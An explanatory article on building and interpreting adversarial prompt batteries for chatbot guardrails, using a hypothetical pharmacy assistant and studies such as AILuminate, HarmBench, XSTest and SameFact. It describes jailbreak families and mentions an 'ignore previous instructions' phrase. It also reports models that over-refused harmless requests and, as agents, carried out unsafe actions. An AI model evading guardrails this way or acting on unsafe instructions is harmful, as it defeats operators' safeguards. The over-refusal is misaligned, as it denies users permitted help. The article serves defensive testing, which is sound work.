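# Adversarial prompt batteries for testing language-model guardrails, and how far their results reflect real users

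## What guardrails are and what a prompt battery tests

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting, piece by piece, what should come next. Companies build chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude around these models and forbid some uses, including help with weapons, malware or fraud. A guardrail is any part of the product that is meant to stop disallowed requests or replies. A prompt battery is a fixed, labelled set of test prompts, many of them hostile. A tester records the settings, runs the whole set against the product, and notes what the guardrails block and what they let through.

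Learning how a guardrail can fail requires different evidence from measuring how often it fails for a product's users. To find the ways it can fail, testers fill the battery with rare and awkward prompts, so the battery poorly represents an ordinary day's messages. The results usually appear as percentages, and it is easy to misread a single percentage as measuring both.

### One message through a deployed chatbot

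Suppose an online pharmacy puts an assistant on its website. The pharmacy rents the model from a large developer and adds its own instructions. A customer asks how many tablets of a certain sleeping medication would be dangerous. The customer may be a parent who has found an open packet, or someone in despair.

The question first goes through an input filter, usually a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories. The filter reads the message before the model answers, so it sees only the request. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes separate classifiers for requests and responses as standard for the most capable models. Simple filters look for banned words or stock phrases of manipulation, such as an order to ignore previous instructions. Better filters take more time and computing power, so developers run them in stages. OpenAI's *Technical report Research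 Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* gives this as the reason for putting smaller, faster classifiers ahead of a slower one that reasons about a written policy. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes the same arrangement; a system card is a developer's document on a model's tests and safeguards. A fast classifier decides only whether a conversation touches biology, chemistry or computer security, and a reasoning model then decides whether the reply falls into a forbidden class. The pharmacy can also add its own filter. Anthropic's *Mitigate jailbreaks and prompt injections* suggests having a small model classify what users submit.

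Besides blocking a request, a filter can steer the model's answer or send the request to another model. A tester who records only "blocked" or "answered" would miss both outcomes. According to Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025), when a classifier flags a possible attempt to produce spam or malware, the system can add instructions to the model's prompt. Some requests to Claude Fable 5 go to another model, Opus 4.8, instead of being refused. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of sessions involve no such rerouting.

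If the filter lets the question pass, the model receives it together with the system prompt, the operator's written instructions on the assistant's role and limits. The pharmacy's system prompt might allow the model to give dosing advice from the patient leaflet and tell it to refer overdose questions to a poisons helpline. The system prompt cannot inspect or block messages itself, and it works only as far as the model follows it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that safety instructions in the system prompt of claude.ai, the company's chat site, improved the handling of harmful requests in both single messages and longer conversations. Anthropic found the same for its Opus 5 model when it compared the chat site with the API, the programming interface that outside developers use, without a system prompt. The pharmacy reaches the model through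 the API, so it cannot assume that results from the chat site apply to its own assistant. *Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier experiments in which minor changes to a system prompt, or to its length, made a model less safe.

The next layer is the model's trained refusal. During training, human or AI raters reward the model for declining harmful requests, and it keeps this behaviour in every product that uses it. This layer has the most information, since the model reads the system prompt, the earlier turns and any documents the product supplies. The model can refuse, answer in part or turn the conversation towards help. Refusals can also vary by account. OpenAI explains in *Path to Astra* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model refuses a broader range of computer-security requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. Two testers who send identical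 prompts from different accounts could therefore get different results.

An output filter checks the model's reply before the user sees it. It can detect harmful text in the reply, which an input filter cannot do because it checks only the prompt. For two of the GPT-5.6 models, OpenAI starts this check while the model is still writing. Classifiers monitor the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it produces text, and pause the stream to the user if they detect a suspicious pattern. A separate check then either blocks the reply or lets it resume.

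Account monitoring works across conversations. Anthropic summarises individual interactions and then analyses the summaries, which can expose an influence operation whose messages each look harmless. OpenAI may send accounts that cross a risk threshold to deeper automated review, and sometimes to a human reviewer. The consequences range from extra monitoring to a ban. The pharmacy's customers all arrive through one business account, so tracing a persistent offender requires an ID for each user, which Anthropic advises developers to assign. A battery of single, unconnected prompts barely tests account monitoring.

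One layer can also hide how well another works. In *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market*, researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks sent 123 jailbreaks, prompts that try to get a model past its refusals, through three unnamed cloud platforms with only the output filters switched on. The filters stopped two replies on one platform, one on another and none on the third, but in many cases the model had already refused by itself, so the filter had nothing to block.

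The opposite mistake is to credit a filter with the model's refusals. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards* (2026) examined a stack of seven safeguards, four of which returned the model's own response to nearly every adversarial prompt. The study found this only because it also scored the model without safeguards. Filters may also work best on requests that the model would refuse anyway. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, gave Google's Gemma-4-31B-IT 647 indirectly worded harmful requests, and it answered 340 of them. Llama Guard 3, one of the filters tested, flagged 26% of the requests that the model refused and 4% of those that it answered. The filter with the smallest gap flagged 63% and 55%, respectively. Adding up the scores of separately tested layers would therefore overstate how much the assembled product stops.

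### The battery and its items

An item is one prompt or one scripted conversation, labelled with the expected outcome. The pharmacy's battery might include a plain request for a prescription drug without a prescription and the same request inside a short story, both labelled "refuse". It would also need benign controls, which are harmless items that resemble harmful ones on the surface, because otherwise a filter that blocked everything would score perfectly. One control might be a nurse's question about the highest safe dose, labelled "answer".

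Testers commonly write a small number of prompts by hand and generate variants from them. Google's *Adversarial Testing for Generative AI*, a guide for developers, suggests starting with dozens of examples per category and expanding them with data-synthesis tools. For two public-facing government chatbots in Singapore, Goh and colleagues wrote 1,600 basic prompts and applied attack templates to get 33,600 harder ones, 21 for each original. A plain request used to generate variants is called a seed request. Two items that differ in a single feature form a matched pair, which can show whether that feature changed the outcome.

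The recorded settings have to include which layers were active. According to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI runs its jailbreak tests on the model without the production safeguards. Goh and colleagues prefer to test the whole application as a black box, looking only at inputs and outputs, as a user would. Testing the model alone makes sense for a developer deciding how to retrain it, but the pharmacy needs to test the whole application because it has to know what its customers can obtain.

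The method comes from software testing, where engineers test one function at a time. In 2020 Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to language systems in CheckList, which used batches of short sentences, often made from templates, to test abilities such as handling negation. Röttger and colleagues did the same for hate-speech detectors in HateCheck (2021). Their tests included harmless sentences that look hateful, such as a reply that quotes abuse to condemn it. With AdvBench (2023), a set of harmful strings and instructions that Zou and colleagues compiled to measure an automated attack, attention moved to chatbots and to the share of attacks that succeed. Mazeika and colleagues then created HarmBench (2024), a standard way to compare many attacks on many models. Goh and colleagues note that Mazeika's team recognised the importance of defences such as separate filters but left them out of the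 benchmarking. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* compared eighteen such defences on malicious and benign datasets and found that performance varied significantly with the style of jailbreak.

### Red teams and samples of traffic

In adaptive red teaming, people or programs attack a system and choose each attempt based on its last reply. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this ability to adapt to a specific system as a key advantage over benchmarks. This kind of testing is harder to repeat, because the make-up of the team, its instructions and the number of attack rounds can all significantly change what it finds. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) observes that automated red teaming, which produces its own success rates, has come to resemble benchmarking, and examines when such rates count as measurements.

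OpenAI uses both methods on GPT-6 Astra. One test is a fixed set of adversarial prompts. In the other, attackers converse with the model over several turns, and the model passes only if it withholds unsafe help in all *n* attempts. This standard is much harder to meet, because if each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker would succeed at least once in 100 attempts with probability 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Real attackers learn from their failures, so their attempts are not independent, and the figure could well be higher.

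The launch of GPT-5.6 shows how widely the results of the two methods can differ. An automated search found a jailbreak that worked across many forbidden computer-security tasks. With the safeguards on, it succeeded in 10% of tasks at first and in none after OpenAI added mitigations. Yet the UK AI Security Institute found other jailbreaks of this general kind in every round of its testing, often within hours. The institute's testers had help that real attackers lack, including live feedback on what the classifiers had flagged. Still, blocking a known attack doesn't show that the safeguards will block others.

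A random sample of traffic, the messages that real users send, also differs from a battery in that nobody chooses its contents for their difficulty. Google says standard test sets should mirror what a model will encounter in the product, while adversarial sets should contain whatever is likely to make it fail. The same document can include results from both kinds of test. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI reports scores on deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic. It also took a near-representative sample of past conversations, had the new model rewrite the final reply in each, and estimated that about 8.6 in every 100,000 turns would violate the harassment policy.

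### Detection rate, false-alarm rate, attack success rate and threshold

The detection rate is the share of harmful items that a guardrail blocks, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it blocks. Palo Alto Networks ran 123 jailbreak prompts and 1,000 harmless ones through the input filters of its three platforms, with every filter at its strictest setting:

| Platform | Harmful prompts blocked (of 123) | Detection rate | Harmless prompts blocked (of 1,000) | False-alarm rate |
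|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65 | 52.8% | 1 | 0.1% |
| 2 | 112 | 91.1% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 3 | 114 | 92.7% | 131 | 13.1% |

Platform 3 caught two more attacks than Platform 2 but raised 125 more false alarms. Of its 131 false alarms, 95 were questions about mathematics.

The attack success rate is the share of hostile items that get a disallowed reply. Goh and colleagues report its complement, the share of safe responses, as a safety score. Neither figure can be calculated from the table. Platform 1's filter let 58 jailbreaks through, but the model may have refused many of them, and someone has to read the replies to find out. Suppose the pharmacy runs 200 hostile items. The input filter blocks 150, the model refuses 40 of the remaining 50, and the output filter stops 4 of the 10 disallowed replies. The detection rate is 75% for the input filter and 97% for the guardrails together, and the attack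 success rate is 3%.

Most filters give each message a score, and the operator picks a threshold above which the system blocks. A lower threshold catches more harm but also blocks more innocent messages, so a detection rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. To account for this, Karne set each filter's threshold so that it flagged 1% of 10,000 harmless prompts from a collection of real chatbot conversations, then ran the harmful requests at that threshold. Four text filters flagged between 74% and 89% of the directly worded requests. Palo Alto Networks' use of the strictest setting does not provide a common standard, because each vendor decides what "strictest" means.

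### From the battery's mix to the pharmacy's

Testers sometimes combine all their results into one figure, the share of prompts that a guardrail handled correctly. On Palo Alto Networks' 1,123 prompts, Platform 1 would score 94.7% and Platform 3 would score 87.5%, although Platform 1 missed nearly half the attacks. If half the prompts had been harmful and half harmless, with the same error rates on each type, Platform 1 would drop to 76.4% and Platform 3 would lead with 89.8%. The tester's choice of mix can therefore reverse the ranking without any change in the filters.

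The choice of individual prompts has a similar effect. Palo Alto Networks took its 123 jailbreaks from a pool of 300 because they had already succeeded elsewhere. The attackers who produced OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set were told to defeat earlier GPT models, so low scores for those models are expected. OpenAI reports that, on a set of computer-security jailbreaks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This is good evidence that the newer model resists these attacks better, but it does not mean that 41% of dangerous requests from real users got past the older model, let alone the full set of guardrails around it.

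For the pharmacy, the traffic mix, meaning the share of each kind of message, can simply be stipulated. Its assistant receives 1,000,000 messages a month:

- 989,000 are ordinary, such as questions about deliveries and repeat prescriptions.
- 10,000 are sensitive but legitimate, like the parent's question about sleeping tablets.
- 900 are plainly disallowed, such as an open request for opioids without a prescription.
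- 100 are disallowed and disguised, with the same sort of request inside a story or behind a false claim to be a doctor.

In a battery with 100 items of each kind, a quarter of the items would be disguised requests, which is 2,500 times their share of the pharmacy's traffic. A random sample of 10,000 real messages would contain one disguised request on average, and more than a third of such samples would contain none.

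## How test prompts are built to isolate one property of a guardrail

The pharmacy's tester writes every item in the battery, and so controls what differs between the two prompts in a matched pair. The tester has no such control over a sample of customer traffic, where people who use alarming words may also write longer messages or ask about stronger drugs. If the filter blocks more of their messages, the sample alone won't show which difference was responsible.

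### Starting from a guess about the design

The tester starts with a hypothesis about how the guardrail works and where that design would fail. Suppose the pharmacy bought its input filter from a vendor and cannot inspect it. The tester suspects that the filter reacts to words such as "opioid" and "overdose", regardless of what the customer means by them. If so, the filter should miss disallowed requests phrased in everyday vocabulary and block innocent questions that contain those words. The tester can then write prompts of both kinds. A hypothesis such as "the filter is weak" is too vague for the tester to work out what to vary.

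Other suspicions call for other contrasts:

| Suspected property | Items to compare | Result that supports the suspicion |
|---|---|---|
| Relies on loaded words | The same request in alarming and in plain vocabulary, plus harmless questions written both ways | Blocking changes with the vocabulary although the purpose stays the same |
| Checks single messages, not the whole conversation | A disallowed request in one message, and the same request spread over several turns that look harmless separately | The filter blocks only the single message |
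| Inspects a limited length of text | One long message with the disallowed sentence near the start, then near the end | Blocking depends on where the sentence stands |
| Works less well in some languages | The same request in English and in a translation that a fluent speaker has checked | The detection rate falls in translation |
| Treats user text and document text differently | The same instruction typed by the customer, then placed in a file that the assistant reads | The filter blocks only one of the two |
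| Checks the input or the output | An alarming question with a harmless answer, and an innocent-looking question whose answer would break the policy | Blocking only the alarming question suggests an input check; blocking only the policy-breaking answer suggests an output check |
| Gives way to claimed permission | The same request with and without an unverifiable claim to be a pharmacist | Blocking falls when the customer makes the claim |

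These contrasts are hard to build because changing one feature tends to change others. Adding harmless text to lengthen a message also makes its topic more mixed, so the length contrast keeps the whole message and moves only one sentence. Translation can soften a request or make it more formal. A lower detection rate in Welsh could also come from either the filter or the model behind it. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that developers rarely do safety training in languages other than English. Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover between 10 and 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. A tester who finds a language gap therefore has to record which layer acted before attributing the gap to the filter.

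### Policy categories and seed requests

The tester next lists what the policy forbids and permits, since every label refers back to that list. Testers can borrow a list from AILuminate, a safety benchmark published by MLCommons, a consortium of industry and academic researchers. It has twelve hazard categories, including violent crimes, privacy and specialised advice. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on version 1.0, defines each category by the reply rather than the request. For example, a reply may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one.

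The pharmacy could not adopt this list unchanged. On the benchmark's medical questions, a response passes if it refuses or gives advice with a disclaimer, and annotators are instructed not to judge whether the advice is accurate. An assistant that stated a dangerously wrong dose and added "consult a professional" would therefore pass. The pharmacy needs its own categories, such as sales without a prescription, altered prescriptions and dangerous quantities, each with examples of what the assistant should still answer.

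For each category, the tester then writes seed requests in plain language. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes MLCommons' first attempt, which began with 725 sentence fragments. People with experience in AI safety wrote the fragments, and two other experts checked each one. Of these, 550 named an activity and 175 expressed a viewpoint. Templates turned the fragments into complete prompts for thirteen types of interaction, such as asking how to do something, whether to do it or what would happen afterwards. This produced 43,090 items in seven hazard categories, or about 59 per fragment. The prompts are short and correctly spelled, with no emoji or links, and most are a single sentence.

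Each of these items is meant to belong to exactly one hazard category, so that a failure points to one part of the policy. Vidgen and colleagues acknowledge that this rule has a drawback. Many real requests about mass-casualty weapons would involve terrorism, but the benchmark's weapons prompts leave it out because it belongs to another category. They also excluded requests that are harmful only in context. Their example is a question about what games 15-year-old boys like, which might come from a parent choosing a present or from a predator. Excluding such requests keeps the labels clear in a general benchmark, but it would remove the pharmacy's hardest cases, including the question about how many sleeping tablets are dangerous.

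For version 1.0, MLCommons dropped the single set of templates and commissioned prompts from three suppliers, in roughly equal shares. The suppliers spread their prompts evenly over the twelve hazards and two personas. The naive persona asks for harmful content directly. The knowledgeable persona has some idea of how safety measures work and adds misleading context, such as a claim to be a safety researcher. The two resulting sets each contain 12,000 prompts, 1,000 per hazard. Suppliers had to record the persona and original language of every prompt, and whether a language model had written or translated any of it.

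These records allow comparisons between personas, but matched pairs would give stronger evidence. If the knowledgeable prompts get more disallowed replies, the reason may be the misleading context, or the suppliers may have chosen different requests for the two personas. Separating these explanations requires testing the same seed with and without the misleading context.

MLCommons' separate benchmark for jailbreaks uses that kind of comparison. In *Introducing v0.5 of the Jailbreak Benchmark from MLCommons*, Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) first measure how often a system responds safely to ordinary AILuminate prompts, then apply known jailbreaks and measure again with the same automated grader. For text-only systems, the baseline prompts are MLCommons' public set of 1,200. The difference between the two rates is the "Resilience Gap". A system that gave safe replies to 95% of prompts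 at baseline and 80% under attack would have a gap of 15 percentage points.

A baseline run is worthwhile for any battery. If the pharmacy's assistant already answers a disallowed request in plain words, the tester can't use a disguised version to measure the effect of the disguise. But the gap between the safe-response rates in the two conditions is an incomplete summary. A system with a rate of 60% in both has a gap of zero, although 40% of its responses are unsafe. A gap of 15 points might mean that the jailbreak changed 15 in every hundred responses from safe to unsafe, or that it changed 20 from safe to unsafe and 5 from unsafe to safe. To tell these apart, the tester has to keep the result for each pair of plain and disguised prompts.

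### Sorting disguises by how they work

Testers often group jailbreaks by the harm they aim at or by whether they succeed. Neither grouping tells an engineer what to repair. Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, instead classify each prompt by the way it manipulates the model. They use four families:

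- Perturbation keeps the meaning of the request but alters its surface, through typing errors or paraphrase, for example.
- Encoding abuse puts the request into an unusual representation or format.
- Overt carriers wrap it in openly readable text, such as a role-play or an appeal to override the rules.
- Composition and ordering break the request into parts, or rearrange it, within a single message.

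Each prompt goes into exactly one category, according to its dominant mechanism, so two organisations should sort the same prompts in the same way. The battery also needs a balanced mix of jailbreak styles. Informal collections tend to favour famous styles over less familiar ones, and a filter can then score highly by detecting a few popular formats.

Within each category, the tester needs several variants. One role-play prompt might fail because its story is confusing, which would be weak evidence about role-play in general. When a prompt that combines two disguises succeeds, that result alone does not show which disguise was responsible. To find out, the tester has to run the plain seed, each disguise separately and the two together.

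This method paper, published in February 2026, is version 0.7 of the jailbreak project and the latest version. MLCommons (2026) states that the paper is "not a Benchmark release". It provides categories and rules for building test items, but no new scores. The consortium lists version 1.0 of the safety benchmark and draft version 0.5 of the jailbreak benchmark as available for testers to run. It had planned version 1.0 of the jailbreak benchmark for early 2026. The paper's categories cover only single messages and exclude instructions hidden in outside documents, so the pharmacy would have to design its own conversation and document contrasts.

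### Benign controls and a two-by-two grid

Benign controls can expose a filter's mistaken blocks only if they share the feature suspected of causing them. *XSTest* (2023), by Röttger, who had led the work on HateCheck, and colleagues, was an early chatbot battery built on this idea. It contrasts unsafe requests with safe ones that resemble them on the surface. A question about how to blow up a balloon, for instance, shares its verb with questions about explosives. One of two Llama 2 set-ups answered that question readily, while the other called it "not meaningful" and did not answer. Several leading models of the time refused safe requests to a substantial degree. The study attributes this to "lexical overfitting", an excessive sensitivity to particular words and phrases. Changing the system prompt altered the behaviour, but not consistently enough to solve the problem.

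The pharmacy can test its own filter for the same weakness with a grid that varies purpose and wording together. One harmful seed asks the assistant to supply a strong painkiller without a prescription. The loaded version names opioids and mentions breaking the law; the neutral version makes the same request in everyday terms. One harmless seed asks whether a customer may carry prescribed painkillers on a flight, again with and without the alarming words. The tester writes 100 items for each of the four cells and records how often the input filter blocks them:

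| | Loaded wording | Neutral wording | Difference due to wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 96% | 58% | 38 points |
| Harmless request | 31% | 1% | 30 points |
| Difference due to intent | 65 points | 57 points | |

The effect of intent is the average difference between harmful and harmless requests with the wording held constant:

[(96 − 31) + (58 − 1)] / 2 = (65 + 57) / 2 = 61 points.

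The effect of wording is the average difference between loaded and neutral versions with the purpose held constant:

[(96 − 58) + (31 − 1)] / 2 = (38 + 30) / 2 = 34 points.

The filter responds more strongly to what customers want than to the words they use, but wording still has a large effect on both harmful and harmless requests. A battery with only harmful requests in obvious language and harmless questions about ordinary matters would have covered just the 96% and 1% cells. It would have missed the effect of wording and made the filter look excellent.

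A filter that responded only to meaning would have the same rate across each row, perhaps 96% for both kinds of harmful request and 1% for both kinds of harmless one. Its intent effect would be 95 points and its wording effect zero. A filter that only searched for loaded words would have the same rate down each column, so its intent effect would be zero.

Since the tester wrote every harmful request in both versions, the 200 harmful items form 100 matched pairs. Their outcomes divide as follows:

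| | Filter blocks neutral version | Filter passes neutral version |
|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks loaded version | 56 pairs | 40 pairs |
| Filter passes loaded version | 2 pairs | 2 pairs |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the pairs in which the outcome changed. The other 58 pairs give no sign that wording mattered. If wording had no effect, the 42 changed pairs should split about evenly, with 21 in each direction. Here 40 went one way and 2 the other. The test statistic is the squared difference divided by the sum:

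(40 − 2)² / (40 + 2) = 1,444 / 42 ≈ 34.4.

If wording made no difference, a statistic above 3.84 would occur by chance about once in twenty tests, and one of 34.4 less than once in a hundred million. For the filter that responds only to meaning, any changed pairs would come from random variation and should split about evenly between the two directions. Three pairs in each direction, for example, would give a statistic of zero.

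The harmless items show the same pattern. The filter blocked 31 of the loaded questions and only 1 of the neutral ones. If it also blocked the loaded version of that one question, 30 pairs changed in one direction and none in the other, and the statistic is 30. If it did not, the counts are 31 and 1 and the statistic is about 28.1, which supports the same conclusion.

A small probability means the drop from 96% to 58% is unlikely to be chance, but the pair may still be badly written. "Strong painkillers" is vaguer than "opioids", so the milder request may be less clear about what the customer wants, and some of the drop could be a reasonable response to that ambiguity. The tester can check by showing pharmacists only the neutral versions and asking whether each request is disallowed. If they can't tell, the pair differs in more than its wording and the tester should rewrite it.

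### Keeping the words and changing a fact

The opposite design keeps the wording nearly fixed and changes what makes the request acceptable. *SameFact* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) does this for agents, models that take actions through software tools. In each of its 300 matched pairs, the task, the earlier observations and the proposed action are identical, and one fact determines whether the action is safe. For instance, an agent might be about to send a data file to an outside recipient. The file contains individual medical records in the unsafe version and only regional totals in the safe one.

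The two prompts in each pair differ in one fact, which concerns authorisation, an explicit rule, the effect of the action or the scope of someone's consent. The settings are code repositories, data transfers and access rights. Each of the twelve combinations of fact type and setting has 25 pairs, so no type or setting dominates the total.

Chen and colleagues tested six models on every pair and measured sensitivity, which is how many percentage points a model's response shifted in the expected direction when the fact changed. They asked for the response in three ways. In the first, the model judged whether to allow or block the action. In the second, it had to take the exact action or stop. In the third and most open, it continued its work and could take the action, choose an alternative or stop.

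All six models were most sensitive when asked for a judgement and least sensitive when free to act. Sensitivity fell from 73.2 points to 42.0 for Qwen3.8-27B, and from 58.8 to 1.7 for GLM-4.7-Flash. As a judge, GLM blocked 59.4% of the unsafe actions and 0.6% of the safe ones. As an agent, it chose all the safe actions and 98.3% of the unsafe ones. So a model's ability to recognise a forbidden request is poor evidence that it will decline to carry one out. The pharmacy's tester should send the assistant the customer's request rather than ask whether it would be allowed.

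A follow-up experiment shows why it is useful to vary features in a grid. It tested every combination of two features of the open and restricted versions: whether the instructions presented the choice as a checkpoint, with no action to follow, and whether the model could choose an alternative action. The checkpoint instructions raised sensitivity in all six models, by 8.4 to 29.3 points. The effect of allowing alternatives varied by model. Under ordinary instructions, it cut DeepSeek-V4-Flash's sensitivity from 42.1 points to 9.7 but raised Mistral Small 3.2's from 19.9 to 38.2.

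For DeepSeek, the drop was 32.4 points under ordinary instructions but only 8.3 under the checkpoint instructions. A tester who had tried alternatives under just one set of instructions might have mistaken that result for the general effect. Even this grid doesn't isolate a single phrase, because the checkpoint instructions contained several cues, so Chen and colleagues treat the result as an effect of the whole protocol.

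### Labels and repeated items

The tester should decide the labels before anyone runs the battery, because people who have seen a plausible reply may be tempted to fit the label to it. At the pharmacy, two pharmacists could each use the written policy to label every item independently, and a third could settle disagreements. They will need more labels than "block" and "answer", because the right outcome for the question about sleeping tablets might be a reply that names the poisons helpline and asks whether anyone has taken the drug. If the pharmacists still disagree about an item after discussion, the policy is probably unclear on it, and the item belongs in a separate borderline set until someone clarifies the policy.

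SameFact illustrates how many problems such a review can find even in a carefully built set. All 300 pairs passed automated checks, and two annotators then independently reviewed 120 of them on five criteria. Both agreed that only the intended fact had changed in 115 pairs, but they agreed that the unsafe version was really unsafe in only 107. In total, 105 pairs (87.5%) passed on all five criteria. Most disagreements were between "pass" and "unclear", and nobody adjudicated them, so the true share of sound pairs may be higher. The 13 disputed unsafe versions still matter, because a model may defensibly treat both versions alike when the unsafe one isn't clearly unsafe, and the benchmark would count that as a lack of sensitivity.

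AILuminate's annotators tend to treat truly ambiguous prompts and replies as benign, and they flag borderline content for further review. This avoids blaming a system for an innocent reading. For a pharmacy, the same practice could hide serious errors, since a harmless reading and a dangerous one may call for very different answers.

Repetition also distorts results, because when a template produces dozens of prompts from one fragment, a filter that misses the fragment may miss most of them, making a single weakness look like dozens. AdvBench and HarmBench both contain repeated requests. For AILuminate, MLCommons let suppliers write variants of new seeds only if the variants were not "essentially the same prompt", and required suppliers to hand over the templates.

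To find repeats, a tester can convert each prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, compare the lists and have a person read the closest matches. Matched pairs will appear among them because they are near-duplicates by design. The tester should therefore compare seeds with one another and keep or remove all versions of a seed together, since a pair that loses one prompt can no longer test the feature it was built for.

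Some items will still be related. SameFact's 300 pairs come from 43 template families, so Chen and colleagues checked whether a few families were driving the results. They repeated the analysis, first resampling whole families together and then leaving out each family in turn. The main results held, and only one model's effect, which was already negligible, changed sign when they removed a family. Items can also be redundant without looking alike. *BenchMIRT*, which the research institute Ai2 released in September 2026, audits benchmarks prompt by prompt to find which capabilities they measure, partly so that researchers can build smaller, more focused sets.

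### Hand-written, generated and collected prompts

Hand-written prompts suit matched pairs best because the writer can control every word. Vidgen and colleagues considered using AI to write their prompts but decided against it, to keep coverage even across hazards and types of interaction. Writing prompts by hand is expensive, and the results tend to be alike. The team's prompts were regular enough for clean comparisons, but the team warned that their match to real-world messages could be "quite low" because it had no reliable data on how people come to harm with AI.

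A tester can use a language model to produce many paraphrases of a seed in minutes, covering more ways of speaking than a few writers would think of. The model can also make changes the tester didn't ask for. A paraphrase may drop the detail that made a request disallowed, or add a polite reason for the request, which turns a test of wording into a test of claimed permission, so someone has to compare each paraphrase with its seed. The model may also overuse certain phrases, and a filter could perform well or badly because of them.

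Collected prompts come from forums, software repositories, research papers or real conversations, and contain tricks that a writer at the pharmacy might never imagine. Maple and colleagues searched public repositories and online lists as well as academic databases, because several important techniques had circulated among practitioners before any paper described them. But a collected jailbreak usually differs from an ordinary request in many ways. It may be long, theatrical, full of claims and oddly formatted, so if it succeeds, the tester knows that the guardrail has a weakness but not which one. Collections also favour attacks that worked well enough on some earlier system for people to share them.

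The three sources work best in sequence. A tester can form a hypothesis from a collected prompt, write a few pairs of prompts that differ only in the suspected feature, and then have a model produce variants for people to check. If the result holds for the collected prompt but not for the pairs, the tester has probably guessed the wrong feature.

Someone should check that the prompts sound like things people would ask, whoever writes them. For AILuminate, fifteen volunteers each read between 30 and 50 prompts across four languages, for a total of 450 to 750 readings. The English sets alone contain 24,000 prompts. A check this small can catch a supplier whose prompts are generally unnatural, but it would miss many individual prompts that sound odd.

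### Private items and renewal

A published battery loses value over time. Its prompts may enter the web text that developers use for training, or a developer may tune a model to pass them. The score then improves, but the guardrail may be no better at handling new requests of the same kind. To address this, Vidgen and colleagues considered withholding a random part of the set, withholding certain types of prompt, delaying publication by some months, or retiring a set once its integrity is in doubt.

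AILuminate has a practice set that developers can use and an official set that stays confidential. MLCommons has published 1,200 of the 12,000 practice prompts. It drew both sets at random from the same pool, so a system should score about equally well on each. If a system gives 24 disallowed replies on the practice set and 120 on the official set, it has probably learned the practice prompts. MLCommons also keeps reserve prompts that it can rotate into the official set to check for the same effect.

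Outsiders cannot check private test prompts for bad labels or careless wording, and may trust the scores less. The prompts also won't stay secret forever, because testing a hosted model means sending them to the company that runs it. The pharmacy might publish or share a few examples from each category, keep most of the battery private, and expect to replace it eventually.

Writing a new battery by hand is slow. In *Jailbreak Distillation*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2025) automated much of the work. They began with 200 seed requests from HarmBench and used existing attack programs and four small open models to create many disguised versions of each. They tried the resulting prompts on the same four models and kept the 500 that defeated the most models. They then tested the set on models that had not been used to build it. A tester can renew the battery by repeating the process with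 newer models and attacks.

The selected single-message prompts succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on average across ten such models, compared with 18.4% for HarmBench's original prompts. A random selection from the same pool of disguised prompts reached 53.1%, so a good part of the gain came from choosing prompts that had already worked on the four small models. Zhang and colleagues tested renewal directly by building a replacement set with none of the first set's prompts and ranking the ten models again. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.822, where 1 means identical order. They agreed on the order of 41 of the 45 possible pairs of models.

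The method is well suited to ranking models, but the attack success rate is hard to interpret. The rate is high because the procedure looks for prompts that succeed. If next year's edition produced a rate of 60%, the models might have become safer, or the new attacks might be weaker. One possible remedy is to grade systems against a reference system, as AILuminate does. Its "Good" grade means a system gives 0.5 to 1.5 times as many disallowed replies as the reference. If testers also run the reference system on the new test, a change in difficulty affects both results.

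A prompt that nearly every model fails does little to distinguish them, so the hardest prompts are not necessarily the most informative. The 500 most successful prompts clearly separated 71.1% of model pairs and covered 77.5% of the original seeds. Picking the best prompts for each seed in turn instead gave a lower success rate, 73.3%, but separated 84.4% of pairs and covered every seed.

For the pharmacy, the method would refresh only part of the battery. It creates new disguises for the same 200 underlying requests, and a developer could train a model to recognise those requests. It also includes no benign controls. Because the procedure picks prompts for their success, they can differ from their seeds in any number of ways, so they are a poor substitute for matched pairs.

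To renew its two-by-two grid, the pharmacy would need new seeds in all four cells, new versions of each seed and another round of labelling. It should run the old and new grids once on the same version of the filter before retiring the old grid. Any difference in block rates then comes from the items, and the tester knows how much of any later change to attribute to them.

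## Running a battery on a live product and grading the replies

A chatbot's name does not identify the system tested. "Claude" can mean a model accessed through the API or the same model on a website with extra instructions and filters, and the company can change either without notice. The tester therefore has to fix as many of these conditions (model, instructions, filters) as possible before sending the first item, and write down the rest.

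### Product or developer interface

The API is much easier to automate, so testers often use it even when they want to know what ordinary users see. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy organisation in Berlin, used APIs to test Google's and OpenAI's models on state elections because technical restrictions kept it from collecting the chatbots' replies automatically. It warned that an API can differ from the chatbot in its parameters and hidden prompts, so the results gave limited insight into what normal users experience. Companies raise the same point about unfavourable results. In 2024, testers for Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* rated about half of the models' answers inaccurate, and Meta responded by calling results from a developer interface "meaningless".

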